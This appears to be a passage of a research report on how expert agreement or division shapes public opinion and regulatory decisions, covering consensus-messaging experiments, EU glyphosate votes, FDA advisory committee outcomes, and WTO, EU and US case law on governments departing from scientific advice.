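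Each group had only about 100 people, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The reassuring texts gave no percentage, so readers had no number to repeat when asked for their estimate. Nobody read the opposing texts side by side, as a newspaper reader might.

### Does more agreement always persuade more?

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine five levels of agreement among scientists about human-caused climate change, from 50% to 99%, and to rate their own belief at each level on a scale from 0 to 100.

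In the control group of 847 people, who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement, so going from 50% to 99% would add about 12 points. This is a stronger response than the low figures produced in Britain and New Zealand, but each participant answered at all five levels, which made the percentage hard to ignore.

As agreement increased, participants also rated the scientists who accepted human-caused climate change as both more skilled and more biased. Near-unanimity might mean that competent people have found the truth, or that they are all defending a shared position. About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% agreement than at 50%. More than half believed less in it at 99% than at 97%, although some of them may have answered carelessly with the two figures so close.

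Lyons and colleagues also found that messages stating a higher level of agreement were not consistently more effective. A government that wants to reassure people about a GM crop may therefore gain little from persuading the last few doubtful scientists.

### When agreement looks like disagreement

Journalists often quote one expert on each side of an argument. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads people who can also see exactly how many experts take each side.

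Koehler showed Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They knew how he had chosen the comments, and they saw the voting figures on the same screen.

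The comments still made strong agreement look weaker. When most of the panel accepted a statement, participants who read the comments also became less convinced that there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided, for example over whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

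A televised debate between an EFSA toxicologist and one of the few scientists who think GM food is dangerous could make the safety of GM food look as unsettled as catastrophic AI risk. Interested parties can easily create the appearance of disagreement this way, since they may need only one credible dissenter whom journalists will quote.

The effects were small, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% in the answers about policy. Koehler found a similar effect on perceived agreement when he used film reviews, but did not test a scientific dispute. He thinks that in an unfamiliar field, people might discount a lone dissenter more readily, or might conclude more quickly that the experts have not reached a consensus.

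Quoting opposing experts is different from admitting uncertainty. A toxicologist who says a safe dose lies between two values is uncertain, but nobody has contradicted her. Gustafson and Rice's review of research on communicating scientific uncertainty separates disagreement from other kinds of uncertainty for this reason. So a safety agency that publishes its margins of error will not necessarily provoke the reaction Koehler found.

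### Do people trust only the experts they already agree with?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues doubt that telling people experts agree will change many minds on divisive subjects. They argue, in a theory called cultural cognition, that people more readily recognise someone as an expert when that person's conclusions fit their own group's values. A voter who distrusts large companies may see a critic of GM food as an independent scientist and a defender as a company spokesman. If she then hears that 97% of scientists think GM food is safe, she may think less of scientists rather than change her mind about GM food.

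In the experiment with the four texts about GM food, people who often bought food labelled as free of GM ingredients found the reassuring texts less convincing. Participants' shopping habits also predicted their worry about GM food better than the text they read did. The texts may still have had an effect, because people's earlier opinions nearly always predict their later ones, even when a message has moved everybody slightly.

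Other experiments found less resistance than the theory suggests. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports that American conservatives and people who did not believe in climate change moved further towards the scientific consensus than other participants. They also had further to move, which may explain part of the difference. Political ideology made no detectable difference in Kerr and van der Linden's British experiment. In Spain, people with a conspiratorial view of the world were more likely to distrust GM organisms, but messages about expert agreement still worked on them.

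Orchinik and colleagues' results support a weaker version of Kahan's argument. Changes in what participants thought of the scientists' skill and bias explained about 12% of the variation in how much their climate beliefs changed, compared with about 7% for demographic characteristics and earlier trust in university scientists. People do judge the scientists, but they can change that judgement when they learn more. Reading a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further two points or so.

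False beliefs may also be easier to correct about GM food than about climate change. In Pew's American survey, 37% of conservatives and 41% of liberals thought GM food was safe to eat, so neither side had much political identity to defend. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes an experiment in which researchers first explained what scientific consensus means and then told participants what most scientists think. This corrected false beliefs about GM food more effectively than those about climate change.

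Another objection is that the messages are vague. Landrum and Slater ask whether "scientific consensus" means a majority vote of relevant experts, near-unanimity, or the weight of the published research. Kerr and Wilson's message about GM food shows why this matters. They chose 97% to match their climate message, and acknowledged that it probably did not reflect the real level of agreement among food scientists. A government that used such a figure could fairly be accused of exaggerating.

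### Small effects and American samples

The effects are small, but other messages do not work much better. Kerr and van der Linden cite a review by Rode and colleagues in which messages about expert agreement shifted climate attitudes by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for climate messages of all kinds. Defenders of these messages reply that one sentence is easy to repeat, and that a small shift across millions of people can matter. They may be right, but people outside a laboratory also hear the other side's messages repeatedly.

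Many of the participants were American, and Americans may respond unusually strongly. Before their British experiment, Kerr and van der Linden surveyed 7,206 people in five countries and compared perceived scientific agreement about COVID-19 with support for a work-from-home policy. The association was strongest in the United States, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and weakest in Spain, at 0.28. The survey does not show why the countries differed, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about applying American results to European disputes over GM crops.

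### When politicians overrule the experts

None of these experiments varied both how much experts agreed and whether a government followed their advice, so they cannot show whether people object more when politicians overrule a consensus than when they choose between divided experts.

Farjam and colleagues came closer in an experiment on COVID-19 policies. According to Kerr and van der Linden, attributing a policy and its justification to a scientist had no significant effect on support for it. But people who read about a policy that isn't attributed to a scientist have no reason to think that scientists oppose it, and open opposition could matter more than missing support. The result therefore doesn't show that a government has little to lose by ignoring its scientists.

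Koehler's question about whether there was enough agreement to guide policy is also close to a question about perceived legitimacy. Participants were more willing to base policy on expert opinion when the economists agreed. If people apply the same standard to real decisions, they should find it harder to accept a veto that overrules experts who agree. But the participants were judging a panel's votes, not a government's decision.

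Supporting a policy differs from accepting the government's right to adopt it. Someone who dislikes GM food may welcome a ban but still think ministers should have listened to their advisers. Someone else may oppose the ban but accept that an elected government was entitled to impose it. An experiment that measured only support would count the first person as satisfied and the second as a critic.

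A direct test would need four groups. Each would read about a new food that a safety agency had cleared, either unanimously or by a narrow majority, and which the government had then either approved or blocked. Participants would rate whether the decision was rightful, separately from whether they liked it. With invented ratings out of 100, the results might look like this:

| | Government approves the food | Government blocks it | Loss from overruling the agency |
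|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency unanimous** | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| **Agency narrowly in favour** | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The loss from overruling the unanimous agency is 20 points larger than the loss from overruling the divided one, so people in this example care about the agreement itself. If both losses were 30 points, people would object equally to governments overruling the agency whether or not its members agreed. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with a popular product, because people who already dislike a food may forgive almost any decision that keeps it off the market.

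A similar experiment on AI would be harder because the messages about climate change and GM food give the share of scientists who accept a claim, whereas researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave probabilities. Experimenters could truthfully tell people either that about half of these researchers put the chance of the worst outcomes at 10% or more, or that nearly half put it lower. The first version would probably alarm people more, so experimenters would have to test both before attributing any change in opinion to the disagreement. Koehler's economists disagreed about whether automation was holding down wages, which tells us little about how people would react to a warning of extinction.

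### From a survey answer to a government decision

Even a message that clearly changed opinions might not change what a government does. Study participants answer within minutes of reading a sentence or two, and their answers have no consequences. A minister has to consider which voters care enough to change their vote and whether their anger will last until the election. A shift of a tenth of a point among people who rarely think about GM maize might not affect her decision, but a large shift among a few thousand farmers could.

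Ministers from countries where the public worried more about GM products were less likely to vote in the EU to approve them. This suggests that public opinion influences ministers' votes, but the comparison is between whole countries whose attitudes developed over many years. It doesn't show how a minister would respond to the small changes in opinion that a survey message produces. Researchers would have to study officials' decisions as well as voters' answers to find that out.

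## Do approval bodies block more often when their experts are divided?

Two approval bodies allow a rough comparison between products that experts agreed on and products that they did not. EU committees voted repeatedly on the weedkiller glyphosate while official agencies disagreed about whether it causes cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, sometimes asks outside experts to vote on a drug before it decides.

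The FDA goes against its experts' advice more often when they are split, sometimes to approve and sometimes to refuse. European governments were more lenient with glyphosate than with GM crops, although the crops had more scientific agreement behind them.

### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

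The two agencies differed partly because IARC looks only for hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer at some level of exposure. EFSA also estimates the risk, which depends on how much glyphosate people take in. Someone could accept IARC's finding and still think that the traces in bread are harmless. But EFSA also disagreed with IARC about the hazard itself.

In *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017), Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the evidence each agency used. They worked for EFSA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and had taken part in the EU assessment, so they give one side's account.

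IARC relies mainly on published research. It knew the companies' unpublished animal studies only from summaries in official reports of 1993 and 2004. EFSA read the original reports, and it counted five further studies as valid, two on mice and three on rats. IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, but EFSA did not. EFSA had more data, though much of it came from an industry that wanted the approval renewed. (IARC, like EFSA, rejected Séralini's rat study.)

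The agencies also weighed the human evidence differently. Some studies comparing cancer patients with other people linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Studies that followed groups of people over time did not confirm the link. IARC considered the link credible, though it could not rule out chance or bias. Most experts in the EU review thought the evidence too weak to class glyphosate as a carcinogen.

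The EU side, which includes EFSA, is sometimes stricter than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. The classifications matched for about half, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC was stricter on 11.

Most agencies agreed with EFSA on glyphosate. The European Commission's *Glyphosate first renewal* calls IARC the only agency with a divergent view, and lists the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and regulators in Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand among those that agreed. Some individual scientists also dissented. In 2023, 291 of them from Belgium and the Netherlands urged their ministers to consider the independent research, according to Nutrition Insight's *EU to reauthorize glyphosate for ten more years*. Agreement was therefore weaker than on the safety of eating GM food, where the dissenters include no international agency like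 IARC.

### Glyphosate stayed on sale

The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002, and in June 2016 governments reached no majority for or against renewing the approval. Because IARC and EFSA disagreed, the Commission extended the existing approval while ECHA examined the cancer evidence. The extension was 18 months, according to ISAAA's *Glyphosate Gets 5-Year Renewal in the European Union* (2017). Governments also agreed to add restrictions on glyphosate's use.

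ECHA's experts concluded by consensus in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classing glyphosate as a carcinogen, and the Commission proposed a ten-year renewal. By then a "Stop glyphosate" petition had collected over a million signatures. After some governments objected, the Commission cut its proposal to five years, partly following the European Parliament's position (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017).

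| Vote | Proposed renewal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing committee, 9 November 2017 | 5 years | 14 | 9 | 5 | No opinion |
| Appeal committee, 27 November 2017 | 5 years | 18 | 9 | 1 | Qualified majority in favour |
| Standing committee, 13 October 2023 | 10 years | 18 | 3 | 6 | No opinion |
| Appeal committee, November 2023 | 10 years | 17 | 3 | 7 | No opinion |

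The count for 9 November 2017 comes from INC, a trade body for nuts and dried fruit. The 2023 figures combine an industry spokesperson's count in Nutrition Insight with the list of countries in *I very much regret this* (2023) from GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops.

In the 2017 vote, the governments in favour represented 65.71% of the EU's population, according to the European Commission's *Summary Report* (2017), just above the required 65%. Three governments that had abstained because they wanted a longer renewal accepted five years as a compromise. Germany secured the majority by switching from abstaining to voting yes. The switch infuriated its environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, according to DW's *EU license for glyphosate extended by 5 years* (2017).

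Governments deadlocked again in November 2022, this time over a one-year extension, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports. The Commission granted the extension anyway, and it also granted the ten-year renewal after the deadlocked votes of 2023. France abstained in November 2023 because it wanted a seven-year renewal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*. A deadlock can therefore make a product look more unpopular than it is, since some governments may object only to the length of the renewal.

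Environmental groups have challenged these decisions in court, with little practical effect so far. In November 2025 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had wrongly refused to review the 2022 extension, but the 2023 renewal had already replaced it. Extensions must be exceptional and last only as long as the renewal procedure needs, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025).

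In November 2026 the same court rejected a case from the campaign group Antidote Europe, which wanted the Commission to review the 2023 renewal itself. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship* recounts that Antidote had relied on IARC's classification and that the Commission had replied that other agencies disagreed with it. The court heard another challenge to the renewal in April 2026 but had not ruled on it by the end of October, according to *Glyphosate* (2026) by Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought the challenge.

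### Why glyphosate fared better than GM crops

Glyphosate fared better than GM crops in votes under the same rules, even though experts were more divided over it. If disagreement among experts made governments more hostile to a product, glyphosate should have fared worse. It won a qualified majority in only a few votes, but GM crops almost never won one. Only three governments opposed glyphosate in 2023, compared with 13 that opposed maize 1507 in 2017.

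But farmers already used glyphosate and depended on it. *Glyphosate licence finally renewed for five years*, an article in the British farming publication Farmers Weekly, called it a "vital agrochemical". Refusing to renew the licence would have taken glyphosate away from farmers, whereas blocking a new GM maize took away nothing they were using. In 2017 President Emmanuel Macron promised to ban glyphosate in France within three years, but according to GMWatch, France had abandoned the idea by 2023.

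In practice, the default outcome also favoured glyphosate. Its approval would have lapsed if nobody had acted, but the Commission could extend it whenever the renewal procedure ran late, and did so several times.

Most EU votes on renewing or extending glyphosate's approval ended in deadlock, which is rare in most fields of EU policy. IARC's warning probably contributed, since the Commission gave the disagreement among experts as its reason for the 2016 extension. The public campaign against glyphosate may have mattered just as much, but it drew on IARC's finding, so their effects cannot be separated by looking at the votes.

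The disagreement seems to have affected the terms of approval more than the approval itself. Glyphosate got a short extension and then a five-year renewal, although EU law allows up to 15 years. EU governments still want to be able to reconsider it regularly. In October 2026 they opposed a Commission plan to approve most pesticides, including substances like glyphosate, indefinitely, according to Swissinfo's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden*.

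### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA's advisory committees have held hundreds of votes, which offer broader evidence of what approval bodies usually do than the case of one contested weedkiller. The committees consist mostly of outside doctors and scientists, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry. They usually meet in public, hear the evidence on a drug, and vote on a question such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

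The vote does not bind the FDA, whose own scientists also review the drug. If the FDA rejects the drug after a favourable vote, it may be following its scientists' advice rather than acting for political reasons. The rejection still shows how an approval body behaves when its outside experts disagree.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or medical devices. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The vote could be compared with the FDA's action in 298 cases. In the table, the last two rows for 2010 to 2021 cover only votes on new drugs.

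| | Votes from 2008 to 2015 | Votes from 2010 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA followed the advice overall | 78% | 88% by November 2022 |
| FDA did not follow favourable advice | 23% | 15% after one year, 3% by November 2022 |
| FDA did not follow unfavourable advice | 19% | 12% after one year, 33% by November 2022 |

Zhang and colleagues found 62 decisions that were stricter than the committee's advice and 21 that were more lenient. These counts overstate how much more cautious the FDA is than its advisers, because committees gave favourable advice far more often than unfavourable advice, which gave the FDA more opportunities to be stricter. The rates in the table, which MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports for the earlier period, differ by only four percentage points.

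Daval and colleagues found that by November 2022 the FDA was more likely to have approved a drug its committee had opposed than to be still withholding approval from one it had supported. Much of the difference between the studies comes from how long the researchers followed the drugs. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that in the earlier sample the FDA initially turned down 48 new products that its committees had supported and later approved 29 of them.

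The FDA had also become less strict over time. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* points out that almost half of the stricter decisions in Zhang and colleagues' sample date from 2008 and 2009. Daval and colleagues did not start counting until 2010.

### What a close vote changes

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement by the share of committee members who voted with the majority. The FDA was more likely to follow a committee's advice when that share was larger (p < 0.001), according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019). Media coverage, speakers from the public and committee members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. EU ministers' votes on GM products, by contrast, were in line with public opinion in their home countries.

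The FDA can depart from its advisers' votes more often without refusing more drugs. In an invented example, advisory committees hold 200 close votes, 100 for approval and 100 against, and the FDA departs from 30% of each group. It refuses 30 of the drugs that narrowly won and 70 of those that narrowly lost, or 100 in total. The committees also hold 200 unanimous votes, 100 for approval and 100 against, and the FDA departs from 10% of each group. It refuses 10 of the drugs that won and 90 of those that lost, so it again refuses 100 drugs, even though it departed from the close votes three times as often.

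In this example, drugs with narrow support are three times as likely to fail as drugs with unanimous support. Division therefore makes a block more likely when the experts would otherwise have agreed that the drug was safe, but less likely when they would otherwise have unanimously rejected it.

Committees supported 149 of the 219 new drugs in Daval and colleagues' sample. If close votes also tend to favor approval, the extra departures from committee advice would probably add some refusals overall.

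When its advisers were divided, the FDA sometimes approved the drug and sometimes did not. In 2018 an advisory committee voted 12 to 8 for volanesorsen, but the FDA had still not approved it by November 2022. In 2019 another committee voted 8 to 5 to delay the cancer drug selinexor until a further trial had finished, and the FDA approved it without waiting.

Tied votes might be the best test, because the experts are evenly split. The FDA approved four of the five products with tied votes in Daval and colleagues' sample. But it rejected the diabetes drug sotagliflozin in 2019 after an 8–8 vote, and five ties are far too few to establish a pattern.

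The FDA also tended to leave things as they were. Committees in Zhang and colleagues' sample held 27 votes on safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product already on sale. The FDA departed from their advice 13 times, and was more lenient in 12 of those cases. When it departed from advice on new products, it mostly kept them off the market, at least for a time. According to BioWorld, the researchers' explanation is that the FDA demands stronger evidence before taking new action under uncertainty, partly because it can ask companies for more data. Not all of these votes were close, but the pattern fits the idea that uncertainty makes the default outcome more likely.

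Disagreement can also lead to approval with conditions, as it did with glyphosate. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* examined disputes among the agency's staff from 2011 to 2015. Eleven of the 12 disputes over whether to approve a drug ended in approval with either a plan to manage its risks or a requirement for further studies. This figure probably overstates how often disputed drugs are approved, because in those years the FDA generally published its internal reviews only for drugs it approved.

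### Aducanumab, an override that let a drug through

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although the agency's advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The FDA overrode its experts to allow a drug rather than to block one. It could have kept the drug off the market by doing nothing.

Such approvals are uncommon. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* also lists eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease that the FDA approved in 2016. Daval said approvals like aducanumab's happened about once a year from 2010 to 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

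Some approvals came years after an unfavourable vote, when new evidence could have changed the committee's mind, so they did not necessarily override the experts. The FDA rarely asked the committee to vote again, though. Of the 66 new drugs that committees voted against, the FDA approved only eight within a year of the vote.

A count of vetoes alone would miss aducanumab, which the FDA approved against its advisers' advice. Regulators can approve a product that experts agree should be rejected, just as they can block one that experts agree should be approved. Daval and colleagues say the aducanumab controversy highlighted how overruling advisers without adequate justification can harm the FDA's reputation.

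### Committees see the hard cases

The FDA sent more than half of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee first, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Drugs that are obviously good may never reach a committee, and experts would agree most about these. Their absence probably makes the difference between cases where experts agree and cases where they are divided look smaller than it is.

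The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. Daval and colleagues suggest that it might organise committees in a way that favours the decision it already wants, or that members might be good at predicting its decisions. Either way, the FDA would appear to follow advice that had not influenced it.

A yes-or-no vote is also a crude measure of disagreement. Zhang told Brennan that the study would miss members who expressed hesitation about their vote, so ten doubtful members who all voted yes would count as unanimous. Members who split 6 to 4 may agree on every fact and differ only over how much risk patients should accept. The voting procedure also affects the result. After the FDA asked members in 2007 to vote simultaneously rather than in turn, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%.

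A close vote may also have the same cause as the refusal that follows it. A badly designed trial can both divide the committee and lead the FDA's own scientists to oppose approval. The FDA might then have refused the drug even if the committee had supported it unanimously. The two studies cannot rule this out because nobody randomly assigned sceptical members to committees.

The FDA's record is therefore fairly good evidence that approval bodies follow their experts less closely when those experts are divided, but weak evidence that division causes refusals. More dissent probably makes refusal somewhat more likely for a new product that most experts support. Glyphosate is only a single case, but it suggests that for a product already on sale, even a warning from a prominent agency may only shorten the next approval. The GM votes are also evidence against any simple rule that divided experts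 lead to more vetoes.

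## What does the law require of a government that blocks a product against expert advice, or amid divided advice?

Governments have more legal freedom to block a product when qualified experts disagree about its safety than when nearly all of them consider it safe. But disagreement alone is rarely enough. Courts and trade tribunals also ask whether the worried experts studied the danger in question, and they often expect officials to explain why they followed those experts.

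Governments can also block a product for social or ethical reasons, even when scientists agree that it is safe, but they need a law that lets them act on those reasons.

### A minority opinion can justify a ban

The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits the health rules that countries can apply to imported food. Under Article 5.1 of its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), a country must base such a rule on a risk assessment. It can use an assessment carried out by another country or an international body.

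The main test of this article was a dispute over beef. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, had banned meat from cattle fattened with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and a WTO panel ruled against the ban, partly because its scientific premises did not match the conclusions of any study the Europeans had submitted.

In its 1998 report on the appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a risk assessment only has to reasonably support a ban and can include minority opinions. The ban doesn't have to match the prevailing science. Governments usually follow mainstream science, but a responsible government may also act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The Appellate Body thought this especially defensible when a danger is imminent and threatens lives. It also refused to require a minimum level of risk.

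The Europeans still lost. The studies they cited on hormone residues in meat had found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly, while the material that pointed to a danger did not examine those residues. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had published work on hormones and cancer, but it concerned hormones in general. One of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, estimated that of the roughly 110,000 breast cancer cases in every million women, one would come from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 cancer cases in the EU, but it gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied such residues himself.

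The Europeans also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to stop them. The Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment could cover misuse, but found that nobody had properly assessed it. A government can therefore cite the risk of misuse as a reason to block a product, as long as someone has properly studied that risk.

Finally, the Europeans invoked the precautionary principle. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether this was a general rule of international law, but held that either way, the principle did not remove the duty to base a ban on a risk assessment.

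### Disagreement is not the same as missing evidence

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows some precaution by permitting provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. The Europeans relied on it in 2003, when they replaced their ban with a permanent ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisional bans on five others. The United States and Canada kept the trade sanctions they had imposed over the old ban, which led to a second dispute, *Continued Suspension*.

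In its 2008 report, the WTO's Appellate Body listed four conditions for a provisional measure:

- The evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment.
- The government bases the measure on the information that is available.
- It looks for the missing information.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Scientific controversy alone does not satisfy the first condition, because assessors can often estimate a risk even when experts disagree. But a single qualified and respected opinion may satisfy it if that opinion shows that the existing evidence cannot support a sufficiently objective conclusion.

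Suppose nine toxicologists consider a food additive safe and a tenth, using the same thorough trials, considers it harmful. The evidence is sufficient, so a government that sides with the tenth has to base its ban on a full risk assessment. If the tenth instead points out that the trials never included children, who may react differently, the government may be able to ban the additive provisionally while it pays for a trial that includes them.

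The panel in *Continued Suspension* had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before it would call the old evidence insufficient, because international standards already existed for most of the hormones. According to Peck, the Appellate Body rejected this approach as too rigid and gave countries more freedom to differ, but still required rigorous science.

A WTO panel should ask whether the scientific opinion behind a ban meets the standards of its field, whether the reasoning is coherent, and whether the results support the ban, rather than decide which scientists are right. In the dispute over the new European bans, the Appellate Body criticised the panel for consulting two scientists who had taken part in the international evaluations that the Europeans were disputing. It overturned the panel's main findings against the bans but did not decide whether they were lawful.

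### The GM moratorium as undue delay

A dispute over the European moratorium on new GM crops reached the WTO in 2003. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, attributes the moratorium to a group of five member states, the Commission, or both. No institution had formally adopted it, so there was no official justification to examine.

In 2006 the panel decided that the moratorium postponed other decisions and was not itself a health measure, so the Europeans did not need a risk assessment to support it. But the SPS Agreement obliges countries to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay", and the panel found that the Europeans had broken this rule. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

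The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* notes that the panel required the Europeans only to finish processing the applications, not to approve any GM product. Pioneer's 2013 court victory over maize 1507 did not lead to an approval either.

The panel also ruled against national bans on GM products that the EU had already approved. The governments had argued that the evidence was insufficient, which would have allowed provisional bans under Article 5.7. But the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these products, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel concluded that a risk assessment was possible, and the governments had not produced one that supported their bans. The committees' favourable opinions therefore made the bans harder to defend.

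### When EU institutions depart from their own scientists

In 1998 the Council of EU ministers banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a case note in the German Law Journal. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health from virginiamycin, and Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

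The court upheld the ban in 2002 and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme. It held that the committee's opinion was not binding, because the scientists had expertise but no democratic responsibility for the decision. It also held that EU institutions could act without proof of harm, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

The court required institutions that depart from their scientific advice to give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as that advice. They can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of comparable weight. The Council could depart from its advice because several national and international bodies had also warned about antibiotic resistance.

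If every competent scientist finds a product safe, this rule makes it hard for officials to block it on safety grounds, because they will struggle to find evidence as strong as the opinion they want to reject. If experts are divided, officials can use the work of the more worried group.

A later case concerned progesterone, one of the hormones in the beef dispute. One EU committee wanted to allow it in veterinary medicines without setting a residue limit. Another thought the science too uncertain to say what level was safe, according to vLex's *Public Health*. The Commission delayed its proposal, and the Court of First Instance held it liable for the delay. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union found the judgment inadequately reasoned because the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow the first committee when others disagreed. The conflicting advice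 gave the Commission a better defence for waiting than the favourable opinion alone would have.

### After approval, doubt counts for less

*Fidenato and Others* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from the prosecution of the Italian farmer Giorgio Fidenato and two others for growing MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. In April 2013 the Italian government asked the Commission for an emergency ban and submitted studies by two national research institutes. The Commission saw no urgent need for a ban. Italy banned growing the maize anyway in July, and in September EFSA found no new evidence in the Italian studies to justify the ban.

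Article 34 of the GM food regulation allows emergency measures when it is "evident" that an authorised product is likely to pose a "serious" risk. Italy's case did not seem to meet this standard, so the Italian court asked whether a government could rely on the precautionary principle alone. That principle requires only possible harm to health and continuing scientific uncertainty.

The Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot rely on the general precautionary principle alone to impose an emergency ban on an authorised GM product. Such a ban requires new, reliable scientific evidence of a significant risk. The general principle covers all food, including products that no authority has assessed, whereas GM products have passed a safety assessment before they reach the market. If governments could use the general principle whenever they lacked evidence of a serious risk, the stricter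 rule for GM products would be pointless. Corcione (2018), in *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, notes that the judgment confirmed a strict interpretation the court had already adopted.

The court gave governments more latitude on procedure. A national government may adopt an emergency ban after officially notifying the Commission, and may keep or renew it until the EU decides whether it should continue. In this case the Commission had never put a draft decision to the committee of member states, so the ban could stay in place. A national court could still strike it down for lack of evidence.

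Disagreement among experts helped the Council more than it could have helped Italy. Virginiamycin was also an authorised product, but the Council was deciding for the whole EU, and the law on feed additives had its own conditions for withdrawing approval. Italy was acting alone, under a rule EU lawmakers had written specifically for emergencies.

### American courts and conflicting specialists

American judges usually review an agency's scientific decisions under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard. They check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and they can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves.

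The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned the Elk Creek Dam, on a tributary of Oregon's Rogue River, a well-known fishing river. The Army Corps of Engineers had predicted that the dam would do little harm to fish. Two new documents then suggested that it might do more, and environmental groups wanted the Corps to revise its environmental study. The Corps's specialists examined the new information and found it too weak to require a revision.

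The Supreme Court sided with the Corps. It held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds opposing views more convincing. Judges must still read the record carefully enough to be sure the agency made a reasoned decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court had gone further in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that licensed new power plants to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment. The commission admitted that nobody could be sure of this. But it had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, and thought the remaining uncertainty too small to affect a decision on any single plant. The Court upheld the rule 8–0. It said that a court should generally be "at its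 most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own field.

The agencies in both cases wanted a project or an industry to go ahead, but the same reasoning would apply to an agency that relied on its experts to stop a dam. Because *Marsh* protects agencies that follow their own specialists, it is little help to a political appointee who overrules them.

American courts sometimes reject an agency's reasoning. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the government for scrapping a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without properly considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court said that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence. An agency that banned a product as dangerous when all its evidence showed the product to be safe would probably fail this test.

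Adler (2021) argued in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that courts should defer less to an agency's science when the agency's decision restricts constitutional rights.

### What the end of Chevron changed

Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The change affects an agency's legal powers more than its scientific judgements.

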